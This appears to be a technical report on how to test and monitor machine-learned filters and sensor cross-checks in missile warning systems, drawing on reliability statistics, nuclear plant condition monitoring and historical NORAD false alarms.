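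Testers can still estimate a failure rate from a test of hard cases if they weight the results by how common those cases are. In an invented example, 5 per cent of launches involve dim, fast-burning missiles, and the filter misses 2 per cent of them. A random sample of 1,000 launches would include about 50 of these missiles, and the filter would miss about one. In a test on 1,000 of these missiles, it would miss about 20, which is enough to estimate the 2 per cent rate fairly well. Multiplying that rate by 5 per cent gives these missiles' contribution to the overall miss rate, which is 0.1 percentage points.

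The calculation depends on the 5 per cent figure, and past launches may be a bad guide to it. If an enemy attacked only with dim missiles, the miss rate would be 2 per cent. Zhao gives a similar example from language models. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another, so its average depends heavily on the assumed mix of the two. The adversary chooses the mix of missiles that a warning filter faces, so it is sensible to report the miss rate for each type of missile as well as the average.

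Passing the hardest cases does not show that a filter will pass the easy ones. Engineers can infer that a bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that software generally has no such smooth relation between stress and failure. A learned filter might keep the dimmest missile in the test and lose a brighter one because the software miscalculated its altitude. Ordinary launches therefore need their own trials, and the rule of three applies to those as well.

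### Evidence from before the test

The calculations so far have left out what the testers knew beforehand. Bayesian inference includes it by giving each possible failure rate a starting probability, together called the prior, and updating these probabilities with the test results. Suppose engineers think the filter is equally likely to miss 1 real track in 10,000 or 1 in 100. With the lower failure rate, it would almost certainly keep all of 83 real tracks, and with the higher rate it would do so about 43 per cent of the time. If the filter keeps all 83, the probability that it has the lower failure rate rises from 50 to about 70 per cent.

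The result depends on the arbitrary assumption that a bad filter has a miss rate of 1 in 100. The engineers may believe only that there is an even chance that the miss rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000. A bad filter could then miss just over 1 in 10,000. No practical number of trials could distinguish it from a good one, so the probability that the filter is good would stay at 50 per cent.

Conservative Bayesian inference turns this kind of worst case into a method. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as the probability that the failure rate lies in each of a few ranges, and then uses the least favourable prior that fits them. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many failure-free trials would justify 99 per cent confidence that software will handle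 its next 46 demands. A standard prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, requires 4,602. When they kept only that prior's probabilities for three ranges of failure rate and assumed the worst within each, the number rose to 46,861, because most of the apparent evidence in the standard calculation had come from the prior's detailed shape.

Strong prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. Salako and Muhammad mention three sources: the record of the same software elsewhere, detailed analysis of its code and the quality of its development. The first may help with a new filter if an earlier version has years of service. Code analysis helps less, because it can check the program that runs a neural network but can't explain the numbers inside it. A developer's good record adds less than one might expect. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, if a method has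 met its target on all of its first five projects, the chance that it will do so on the sixth is 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Salako and Muhammad accept that demonstrating ultra-high reliability is often infeasible, and that the stated beliefs strongly influence the answer their method gives.

### When trials are not independent

Real missile tracks come in groups. A country tests the same missile several times from the same site, and a regional war produces salvos of similar rockets. If the filter keeps one track in a group, it will probably keep the others, which therefore add little evidence. Survey statisticians handle this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how similar results are within a group. If the 83 tracks came in groups of about ten with ρ = 0.5 (invented figures), they would provide only as much evidence as about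 15 independent tracks. The upper bound on the miss rate would rise from 3.6 per cent to about 18 per cent.

Nobody can be certain that trials are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines how slight doubt about independence affects an assessor's confidence. Its example is a protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, with a target failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands. If the tests are independent, it takes about 46,000 trials without a failure to reach 99 per cent confidence that the system meets the target. If the assessor sees a 5 per cent chance that the results are positively correlated, worst-case confidence first rises as failure-free trials accumulate, then falls towards zero.

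A long enough run of tests without a failure starts to look suspicious, because the tests may have been too easy or the method of judging the answers may have missed errors. If every result repeated the first, a system that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 would have a 99.99 per cent chance of passing any number of tests. The fall to zero depends on taking this extreme possibility seriously. Testers can guard against it by varying the missile, season, satellite and viewing angle, and by planting known failures to check that the test equipment detects them. Spending money on varied trials makes more sense than spending it on a greater number of similar ones.

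### What survives retraining

Adding new weapons to the training data, as Northrop proposed, means retraining the filter, which can change every number in the model. The new version might recognise a new missile but discard one that the old version always kept, so the old version's record is not direct evidence about the new version.

Testers can quickly run stored tracks through the new version, and any tracks that the developers kept out of training still count as fair trials. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) defines a compatible update as one that gives the right answer in every case where the old model was right and users trusted it. A rerun can check this only for the stored tracks. If the new version detects all 83 again, it could still miss up to 3.6 per cent of other real tracks.

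Stored tracks also become less useful for testing each time the developers adjust the model in response to the results, because the test set becomes a little more like training data. There are few recordings of a new missile, and the developers want them for training, which may leave none for the test.

A rerun can't replace experience in live service. If the Space Force retrained the filter every year, each version would meet about 65 real launches, and a year without a miss would bound its miss rate at only 4.6 per cent. Ten such years would still provide only about 65 trials of each version. Retraining therefore limits the evidence about any one version, and the developers should weigh that loss against the expected gain in performance.

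Changes outside the model can also invalidate a claim. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals mainly with robots, lists firmware updates and replacing or recalibrating a sensor among the changes that can do this without any visible failure. It recommends targeted tests after minor changes and a new evaluation when core behaviour changes.

If a tester finds a miss and the developers retrain the model to correct it, the tester can either restart the count or keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix made no difference. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that the second option is more cautious. Under that option, one failure raises the total number of trials needed from 4,602 to 9,229 with the standard prior, and from 46,861 to 52,320 with the conservative one. With some priors, no number of clean trials is enough after a single failure. Even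 this approach assumes that the fix did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that only another long run without failures can show that a fix has not done so.

### Claims small enough to test

Recent work on learned components mostly avoids proving extreme reliability directly. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, divides the claim into parts, using the example of a neural network that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The safety target allows the system to miss a sign in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. Testing that directly would take about 15,000 runs without a miss. Pai instead has the system examine 12 images and report a sign if it finds one in at least 6. If the images are independent, the network can miss a sign in up to 10 per cent of images and the system will still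 meet its target. By his calculation, checking the network takes at least 26,393 independent images, which are much easier to collect than taxi runs.

The reduction in testing comes from assuming that the 12 images are independent, but they show the same sign through the same camera in the same weather. If fog made all 12 succeed or fail together, the system would miss 10 per cent of signs, 500 times the target. A warning filter that scored the same missile several times during its flight would have the same problem.

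In other recent methods, the number of trials needed grows quickly as the target failure rate falls. *CORE-RL* (2026) certifies learned control policies in simulation. Its examples aim for a failure rate of at most 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, for which its formula requires 45 clean runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a target of one failure in a billion, which takes three billion clean samples, or fewer if a mathematical proof covers part of the possible inputs. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying the same target with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on sampling error. With a margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, that inequality requires about two billion billion samples, whereas the formula for clean runs requires 4.6 billion. Neither number is feasible with real missile launches.

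System designers can also require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines never let designers assume a failure rate lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. At Sizewell B, the target was 1 in 1,000 for the software-based protection system and 1 in 10,000 for a separate hardwired system. If the two fail independently, meeting both targets gives a combined failure rate of 1 in 10 million, which the station required for its protection system as a whole.

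In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that they can support narrow claims about AI agents, but not broad ones. They recommend setting conditions under which a claim expires. Their review covers agents that pursue goals and use tools, and it excludes simpler machine learning such as the track filter, but the advice applies there too. If the trial contained 83 independent real tracks, Northrop could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the filter misses fewer than 4 per cent of single launches of the kinds in the log. The claim would expire when anyone changed the model, the sensors or the ground software, and it would not cover new missiles or mass launches.

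## Cross-checking sensors to find faulty or false readings

### Test data on a live display

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's command post in Colorado showed a massive missile attack on North America that no sensor had detected. NORAD was testing new warning software with a simulated attack, and the simulation reached the live display. The test plan called for using an off-line backup system, according to the Space Force. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in a memo in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The staff on duty could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and the system automatically passed the warning to other command centres. Ten fighters and the President's emergency command aircraft took off, without the President, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

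The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. But the infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars detected nothing. The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly, and officers there noticed the contradiction within a minute. By Brown's account, officials ruled out an attack in less than six minutes. An Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, gives the time as eight minutes.

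Hartinger (1980), the general commanding NORAD, wrote that his investigators could not reproduce the failure after four months of work. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The National Security Archive describes newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape as a distortion.

The missing check was on the data's provenance, the record of where data came from and what has happened to them since. Evidently nothing between the simulation and the display checked whether a launch message came from a live sensor. Officers had to find that out themselves from the sensor data, which reached them by another route.

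NORAD responded by building a $16 million test facility away from the command post to separate testing from operations, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Physical separation is a stronger safeguard than a label saying "test", because software can lose or ignore a label. But engineers then test a copy of the live system, and they have to show that the copy still matches it.

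Two more false alarms, on 3 and 6 June 1980, had a different cause. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that a faulty chip randomly changed some zeros to 2s. SAC's bomber crews started their engines. When SAC telephoned, NORAD's staff said they had no sign of a launch, because they could not see what their own equipment was sending.

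NORAD then added a display of its outgoing messages, changed the format of the filler, and wrote software to check that each message still matched its source data. SAC's duty officer previously had to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. After the change, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data.

Hart and Goldwater list four alerts in 1979 and 1980 that were serious enough for a conference of senior officers. One came from a radar that picked up a falling rocket body and reported a launch. Another was a real Soviet training launch whose path briefly seemed to point at the United States. The other two came from the test data of November 1979 and the faulty chip of 3 June. Comparing one sensor with another can expose an error like the radar's, but the test data and the chip caused errors after the sensors had worked correctly, so exposing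 those errors required comparing the sensor readings with the display. NORAD spokesmen thought computers or communications equipment produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

### Predicting each sensor from the others

Automatic cross-checking is better documented in civil nuclear plants. A plant has many sensors that measure related quantities, so a reading that doesn't fit the others suggests a fault. The company Curtiss-Wright described a simple case at a regulator's meeting, in slides collected in Iyengar's *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (2026). A bearing's oil temperature had risen by about 20 degrees Fahrenheit although the control system showed the oil pump running. The pump had tripped off without triggering an alarm.

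Software can make this kind of comparison across dozens of sensors at once. One common method is autoassociative kernel regression. Engineers first store many past sets of readings from times when every sensor was accurate. Each stored set Xᵢ contains one reading from each sensor. When a new set x arrives, the software measures its distance from every stored set, adding up the squared differences over all the sensors j:

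dᵢ² = Σⱼ (xⱼ − Xᵢⱼ)²

It then gives each stored set a weight that falls with distance:

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2h²)

The setting h controls how quickly the weight falls. The prediction is the weighted average of the stored sets:

x̂ = Σᵢ wᵢXᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The residual is the difference between a sensor's reading and the value a model predicts for it, written rⱼ = xⱼ − x̂ⱼ. If the sensors are working properly and the plant is in a familiar state, the residuals should be small and scattered around zero. Engineers usually rescale the readings first, because otherwise a pressure in the thousands would outweigh a temperature in the hundreds.

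The multivariate state estimation technique also compares new readings with stored ones, but it calculates the prediction as

x̂ = D (Dᵀ ⊗ D)⁻¹ (Dᵀ ⊗ x)

D is a table whose columns are the stored sets, and ⊗ is a measure of similarity that replaces ordinary multiplication. The last bracket measures how closely the new readings resemble each stored set. The inverse corrects for stored sets that resemble one another, so a state that the engineers recorded a hundred times does not get a hundred times the weight.

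Both methods are easier to inspect than a neural network, because an engineer can look up which past readings produced a prediction. But they depend just as heavily on their examples. Kernel regression predicts by averaging stored readings, so its predictions can never fall outside the range of those readings. If a plant enters a healthy state that nobody recorded, every sensor may appear faulty.

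### How many readings it takes to declare a fault

A single large residual might only be noise. To decide when a run of residuals amounts to a fault, engineers often use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The test compares two explanations. Either the residuals are centred on zero with standard deviation σ, or a fault has shifted their centre by an amount M. After n readings the software calculates

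Λₙ = Σ (M/σ²)(rᵢ − M/2)

The software keeps a running sum, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the residuals are under a fault than under normal operation. Residuals above M/2 raise the sum and those below M/2 lower it, where M is the mean residual expected under a fault. The software declares a fault when the sum rises above ln((1 − β)/α) and declares the sensor normal when it falls below ln(β/(1 − α)), where α is the false-alarm rate and β the miss rate. Between the two limits, it waits for another reading.

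Suppose α is 0.001, β is 0.01 and the shift to be detected is one standard deviation. The upper limit is ln(990), or about 6.9, and the lower limit is about −4.6. If the sensor really has shifted, each reading adds 0.5 to the sum on average. Wald's formula for the average number of readings needed then gives

(0.99 × 6.9 − 0.01 × 4.6) / 0.5 ≈ 14

The sequential test needs about 9 readings to reach a decision on a healthy sensor. A test with a fixed number of readings would need about 30 for the same two error rates.

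The wait depends strongly on the size of the fault. A test set to detect a fault of half a standard deviation takes four times as long, or about 54 readings, while one set for three standard deviations usually needs only one or two. A slowly drifting sensor may therefore go unnoticed for a long time and then cross the limit fairly quickly.

The false-alarm rate in this calculation applies to each verdict, and the software starts a new test after every verdict. With one reading a second and a verdict about every 9 readings, it would reach about 9,400 verdicts a day on each healthy sensor, and about nine of them would be false alarms. Reducing these to one a year would require an α of about 3 in 10 million. In theory, this would only double the average time to detect the fault, to about 30 readings.

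The sum assumes that the residuals follow a normal distribution, even in its extreme tails, and that each reading is independent. Either assumption can fail in practice. Engineers have little data from the extreme tails. Readings one second apart usually contain much the same noise, so a short disturbance can push the sum over the limit as if it were many separate pieces of evidence. Testers should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on long recordings of healthy sensors instead of relying on the α that the designers chose.

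### When one bad sensor corrupts the others

The prediction for each sensor depends on all the readings, including any bad ones. A fault in one sensor can therefore shift the predictions for healthy sensors and make those sensors look faulty. Engineers call this spillover.

Suppose three sensors normally rise and fall together, and a model has stored sets of their readings across the whole range. The true value is 1 for all three, but the first sensor is faulty and reads 4. The stored sets closest to (4, 1, 1) are those near (2, 2, 2), so the model predicts 2 for every sensor. The residuals (reading minus prediction) are 2 for the faulty sensor and −1 for each healthy one. The faulty sensor's residual therefore understates the fault by a third, and each healthy sensor shows an error a third the size of the fault.

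If the standard deviation of the noise is also 1, the test described above would flag the faulty sensor after about 5 readings. A matching test for downward shifts would flag both healthy sensors after about 14 readings, so an operator would see three faults when only one sensor was faulty. With ten sensors that move together, only a tenth of the fault would spread to each of the others, so adding related sensors reduces spillover.

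Software can limit the damage by removing the first sensor it flags and recalculating the predictions from the rest, if that first flag is correct. Removing a sensor also reduces redundancy. When only two of three sensors remain, a disagreement between them no longer shows which is wrong. A proper test introduces a fault of known size in each sensor in turn, records which sensors the software flags and in what order, and then repeats this with one sensor already missing.

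None of these checks detects sensors that drift together. If all three read 1 unit too high, their readings match those of a normal state at a slightly higher level, so every residual is zero. Technicians can catch shared drift only by comparing at least one sensor with an outside reference. For example, they could recalibrate one sensor in the group at each refuelling, taking the sensors in turn.

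### What the US nuclear regulator has reviewed

If monitoring software can identify the sensors that have drifted, technicians can recalibrate only those. In 2012, American nuclear plants had to recalibrate every safety-related sensor periodically, typically at each refuelling, and in some plants this work delayed the restart. Coble, Meyer and colleagues (2012) report in *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension in Nuclear Power Plants* that monitoring at Sizewell B in Britain had shown that sensors can stay within tolerance for eight years or longer.

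The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, has moved slowly on this kind of monitoring. A report it published in 1995 concluded that plants could monitor calibration drift without disturbing the instruments. According to the NRC, the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, asked in 1998 for approval of a method to extend the time between calibrations. The NRC accepted the general method in 2000 with a list of requirements, but each plant still needed a change to its own licence. The requirements include accounting for uncertainty in the model's predictions and keeping the monitoring computer from interfering with the safety instruments. The NRC later commissioned three volumes of technical guidance from the University of Tennessee. Hines (2009) explains that the first volume compares the published research with those requirements.

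NRC staff trained a neural network on four hours of simulated full-power operation in *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor Recirculation Pumps* (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025). The network learned to reproduce seven readings, including reactor power, pump flow and seal pressures. The alarm depended on the average squared difference between the readings and the network's reproductions of them. A second network then identified the fault from a list of six.

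The staff first set the alarm threshold at the largest error in the training data. Normal operation triggered false alarms, so they doubled the threshold. The first network then detected the faults in all 27 simulated runs that contained them, after 7.4 seconds on average. The second network identified all 27 correctly. By the rule of three, the failure rate on such faults could be as high as 11 per cent.

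A seventh fault, a leaking heat exchanger tube, gave the more useful result. The first network couldn't distinguish it from normal operation because the seven readings did not capture its effects, and no choice of threshold can fix that. When the staff retrained the second network to include the leak, it performed worse overall, and its handling of the original six faults changed too. The second network also has no "none of these" output, so it gives every input one of the names on its list. A missile classifier with the same design would label a new type of missile as one of the types already on its list.

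All these data came from a training simulator, which produces cleaner readings than a real plant. Villarreal and colleagues also introduced the training faults suddenly and at a fixed time, and they do not know how the second network would respond to slow drift, which is the fault calibration monitoring most needs to find.

In a separate exercise, the NRC and two national laboratories rehearsed a safety review. Argonne prepared a mock application for software that monitors the sodium purification system of an experimental facility, and Sandia evaluated it. The software compares sensor readings with a physics model and ranks the likely faults, including sensor faults. Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025) list the reviewers' questions in *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* Several concern where cross-checking tends to fail, such as how the software decides that a sensor is faulty,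 what happens after it removes one, and how the engineers set the threshold. The presenters also say that the most accurate model may not produce the safest system, and that future work should derive the required accuracy from the effect on safety. They presented a draft report in March 2026, according to the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

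Regulators and companies from several countries held a similar exercise on software that looks for anomalies in live plant data. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), they recommended independent checks of the data, records that let auditors trace where the data came from, and tight limits that stop the software from operating outside the conditions it was trained on. For decisions with serious consequences, they wanted fixed rules or a physics model to corroborate the AI's output.

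The rules for learned models are not yet settled. In May 2026 Iyengar, an NRC branch chief, said the agency was developing a possible framework for evaluating machine learning in one part of condition monitoring. The NRC has also explored basing the depth of a review on the equipment's importance for safety, the monitoring software's role, the consequences of its failure and the maturity of the technology. These are research reports and exercises, not approval of neural networks for checking safety sensors.

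### Two sensors with different physics

Missile warning relies on a simpler cross-check, the two-sensor rule, which combines infrared satellites with radar. Infrared satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so a forest fire that looks like a launch in the satellite data will not appear as a missile on radar. The military calls this combination dual phenomenology, and Hart and Goldwater describe it as already a fundamental feature of the American system in 1980.

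Confirmation takes time because the missile must first come into the radar's view. According to Hart and Goldwater, this happens minutes after launch for a submarine-launched missile and takes several minutes longer for an ICBM. The submarine's missile may also arrive sooner, in which case waiting for the second sensor would take up a larger share of the warning time.

The benefit also depends on how often both sensors are wrong about the same event. If each gives a false alarm with probability f, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both give one is

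P(both) = f² + ρf(1 − f)

The table uses f = 0.001, the invented figure from the earlier example of two sensors.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that both sensors give a false alarm | Improvement over one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 | 500 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 2 times |
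| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | None |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between two sensors' false alarms, which would look negligible in most fields, removes more than nine-tenths of the benefit of cross-checking. When one sensor gives a false alarm, the other does so about 1.1 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent. Correlation has much less effect on missed launches. If each sensor misses 1 per cent of real launches and an alert requires both, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the overall miss rate only from 1.99 to 1.89 per cent.

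John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiment gives some idea of how large such effects can be in software. Its 27 programs all tackled a simplified missile defence problem, deciding from radar reflections whether an object was a threat. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of a million inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126. A similar tenfold increase in shared false alarms would raise the figure in the table from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000.

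That comparison is only a rough guide. Knight and Leveson's programmers all worked from the same specification, whereas a satellite and a radar have different hardware and detect different things, so they should share fewer errors. Two learned models could share more errors than two separately written programs, particularly if their developers trained them on the same examples. No public source gives the correlation between errors in American warning sensors, and shared errors should be too rare to measure directly.

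Operators can also create a correlation by using one sensor to direct the other. If a satellite reports a possible launch, they may reasonably point the radar at the expected path and accept a weaker signal there. If this raises the radar's false-alarm rate from 0.001 to 0.02 in those cases, the chance of a false confirmation rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 50,000, even though both sensors are working as designed. Testers therefore need to measure the radar's error rate both when a satellite has directed it and when it searches alone.

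### One shared model as a common-mode failure

Fusion software such as NORAD's Pathfinder can combine weak signals from several sensors to reveal an object that none of them would show clearly alone. However, if the same learned model interprets both the satellite and radar data, they are no longer independent checks, and an error in the model can produce a false alarm that both appear to confirm.

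Suppose a shared model makes such an error on 1 in 10,000 harmless events, and that each sensor otherwise gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, independently of the other. False confirmations would then occur on about 1 in 9,900 harmless events, nearly all of them caused by the model. Eliminating the sensors' independent false alarms would only reduce this rate to 1 in 10,000.

Separate models don't fully solve this problem. Developers might use satellite records to label the training data for a radar classifier. If the satellites misidentified some events, the classifier would learn the same mistakes. The two models could also share a simulator, a map, a clock or data-preparation software. To look for such links, testers can add a realistic missile signal to one sensor's data while leaving the other's empty, and check that the system reports a disagreement. They can also compare the two models'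 errors on the same events, since separate accuracy figures don't show whether the errors overlap.

In the older American system, other command centres could check some of NORAD's warnings. GAO reported in 1985 that these centres processed warning data with different hardware and software from NORAD's. They could compare their own calculations with NORAD's for attacks by submarine-launched missiles, but according to Hart and Goldwater, they depended on NORAD's analysis for radar warning of ICBMs. In 1979, direct sensor data helped officers see that NORAD's display was wrong. If every command centre used one fused picture from one model, they could no longer make this comparison unless the designers kept a separate path.

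### Confidence scores and data provenance

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) requested software that would fuse sensor data with video and intelligence reports. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, does not mention nuclear warning, but it is the most detailed public statement of what the Pentagon wants from fusion software. The output must include transparent reasoning, confidence scores and data provenance. Companies must also document their algorithms, models, training data and test data so that the government can evaluate them.

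Recording where data came from helps keep out test data and also helps stop software from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the odds of an attack start out even and a satellite report raises them to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. If the same report also arrives in another centre's summary and the software counts it as new evidence, the odds rise to 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99 per cent. The software can avoid this error only if each report lists the sensor readings it is based on, so confidence scores without that record are hard to combine safely.

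A test of provenance should include simulated messages, old recordings, duplicates and messages with missing records, and should check that none of them counts as a live, independent detection. Knowing a message's origin is not enough, because in 1980 a faulty chip changed the contents of messages from NORAD after the analysis. The record also has to let the receiver confirm that the contents have not changed.

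A reading can be false even when its provenance is correct. In 1960 a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive. In 1983 sunlight reaching a sensor set off a Soviet alarm. In both cases, a perfect provenance record would have traced the warning to a genuine detection.

DIU's request requires new data to reach the display within five seconds, and preferably two, but sets no limit on misses or false alarms and no standard for the accuracy of the confidence scores. The request lists a demonstrated ability to validate the models against realistic test cases only among the features that would set a bid apart. A company could therefore meet every publicly stated requirement with software whose confidence scores were badly wrong, though the Pentagon may have stricter requirements in classified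 documents.

The request also calls for the software to update its models of weapons' performance continuously and to support anything from human review to automated workflows. Continuous updates would quickly make any test result out of date. People compared the display with the sensors in 1979 and 1980, but in an automated workflow the software would have to make that comparison itself.

### What carries over from power plants to missile warning

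The civil methods suit routine checks of a warning sensor's health. Warning radars regularly track satellites whose orbits other instruments have measured precisely. Engineers can therefore calculate a satellite's expected position, subtract it from the radar's measurement and run a sequential test on the residuals. Stars can serve as the reference for an infrared sensor. These checks have one advantage over those in a power plant, because the reference comes from outside the group of sensors and would reveal a drift that they all shared.

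The tests for spillover and sensor loss also apply here. As with the leaking heat exchanger, a monitor can't detect a fault that leaves no trace in the data it receives.

Judging whether a launch is real differs from monitoring a plant, where a large residual usually means a faulty sensor or machine. In missile warning, the most important event, a mass attack, would also produce a large residual in a model trained on peacetime data. Software that treated every large residual as a sensor fault could discard the attack it was supposed to report. Tests therefore have to include real and simulated launches and check that the sensor monitor does not reject them as faults.

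Warning sensors also overlap less than a plant's instruments, which measure the same process at the same moment, year after year. A satellite and a radar usually observe different parts of a missile's flight. Software can predict where the radar should find a missile that the satellite has detected, but it gets only a few readings to check that prediction. If an infrared sensor gave a reading every ten seconds, a test that needed 14 readings would take more than two minutes, which is much of the time that a missile's engine burns.

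Plant operators who doubt their instruments can usually shut the reactor down while they investigate. Missile warning has no equivalent safe choice, because disconnecting a doubtful sensor increases the chance of missing an attack, while continuing to trust it increases the chance of a false alarm. After the 1980 incidents, Hart and Goldwater worried whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack that began while they were still tracing false data. A test of automatic cross-checking should therefore include a real launch that occurs after the software has declared a sensor faulty.

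## Monitoring a model in service, including against deception

A learned model can make errors even when every sensor feeding it is working properly. Its tests covered the missiles, weather and equipment of one period, and all of these change. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, models in service are certain to encounter conditions missing from their training data and to behave in unexpected ways. Residual tests on the sensors would not reveal this behavior, so operators also need to monitor the model itself.

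The Space Force has not published how it would monitor Northrop Grumman's track filter, but the filter's published figures (about 6,500 tracks a month, of which about five are real) give a good idea of what each monitoring method could do.

### Shadow operation

Shadow operation means running a new model on live data beside the existing system without letting it affect the outcome. Engineers would feed the filter every live track and record its scores while operators kept working from the unfiltered display. A disagreement would trigger a review, for example when the filter would have removed a track that operators judged to be real. Some developers of self-driving cars do something similar. According to the National Academies, their cars selectively record data when the software and the driver disagree, which leaves engineers with less to store and label.

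Shadow operation runs a filter on live data while operators continue to make the decisions. Live data are a fairer test than old logs because they come from the current sensors and can't have leaked into the training set. But if the filter and the operators both dismiss a dim missile, there is no discrepancy to prompt an investigation. Shadow operation also records real launches no faster than ordinary service does.

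Monitoring gets harder once the filter goes live. In shadow operation, operators look at every track, and engineers use their verdicts as labels, the correct answers for scoring the model. If the live filter removes tracks, nobody labels them. Engineers could send a random 1 per cent of the removed tracks to operators, about 52 a month. But if the filter lost 1 per cent of real tracks (an invented rate), it would lose one about every 18 months, and the sample would include one about every 150 years. Comparing the removed tracks with radar data and known launches would be a much better check.

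### Why accuracy is hard to track

Labels are scarce in many fields. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* that labels can be expensive, need human work, or be unavailable because the model predicts something that has not happened yet. In missile warning, a foreign test launch may be labelled once other sensors or intelligence confirm it, but there are no labelled examples from a nuclear attack.

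Even quick and perfect labels would not be enough to detect a decline in the filter's performance reliably, because so few real tracks arrive. If its miss rate rose from 1 to 5 per cent, there would still be a 44 per cent chance that it kept all of the roughly 16 real tracks arriving in the next three months.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore monitor disagreement instead of accuracy. Their method creates many slightly different versions of a model's last layer and counts how often each version's answers differ from the main model's. Engineers first record the highest disagreement rate for each of many batches of familiar data. In service, the monitor raises an alert when the highest rate on a new batch exceeds, say, 95 per cent of those recorded values. The method needs no labels, but the versions share every layer except the last, so they can all make the same mistake.

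Another approach combines a few true labels with many that a model has guessed. *Prediction-powered* monitoring, as described in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), estimates the error rate as

error rate ≈ (average error using guessed labels) + (average correction from true labels)

This could work well for false tracks, which operators label every day, but for missed missiles the correction would depend on a few real tracks a month.

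### Testing the inputs for drift

Drift is a gradual change in a sensor, or in the data a model receives, that makes earlier test results less applicable. A drift test compares a recent batch of inputs with a reference set. One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), divides the values of a feature such as speed into bins and calculates

PSI = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of recent inputs in bin i and qᵢ the share of reference inputs. Engineers often set the alert at 0.2.

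Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran PSI and four other tests on census data for 30 simulated days in which nothing drifted. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alert on all 30 days. It did so on about 12 days with 150 records, fewer than two with 200, and none with 300. Chance explains most of these alerts, because even when nothing has changed, PSI averages roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the batch size. With ten bins and 50 records, that is 0.18, almost at the alert threshold. The track filter receives about 217 tracks a day, or nine an hour, which is barely enough for a daily check and far too few for an hourly one.

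The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of a feature, did much better. It averaged less than one false-alert day in 30 and detected strong drift on up to 90 per cent of the days when it was present. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, raised equally few false alerts but detected almost none of the drift. A monitor that rarely raises false alarms may be insensitive, so testers also have to insert known drift and check that the monitor detects it. The paper's tables show identical counts with and without a stricter threshold for multiple features, although Singh concludes that the threshold reduced false alarms.

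Drift tests are poor at detecting a new type of missile. If all five real missile tracks in a month came from a new type, the share of tracks in any bin would change by less than 0.1 percentage points. A bad fire season could shift the whole distribution without affecting how the filter scores missiles. The tests are more useful for detecting a change in a satellite or in the ground software, which would affect nearly every track.

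### The monitor's own false alarms

A monitor that checks the model every hour, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alert each time, would raise about 438 false alerts over the 8,760 hours in a year, or more than one a day. If the model left its tested conditions once a year and the monitor detected this, about 1 alert in 440 would be genuine.

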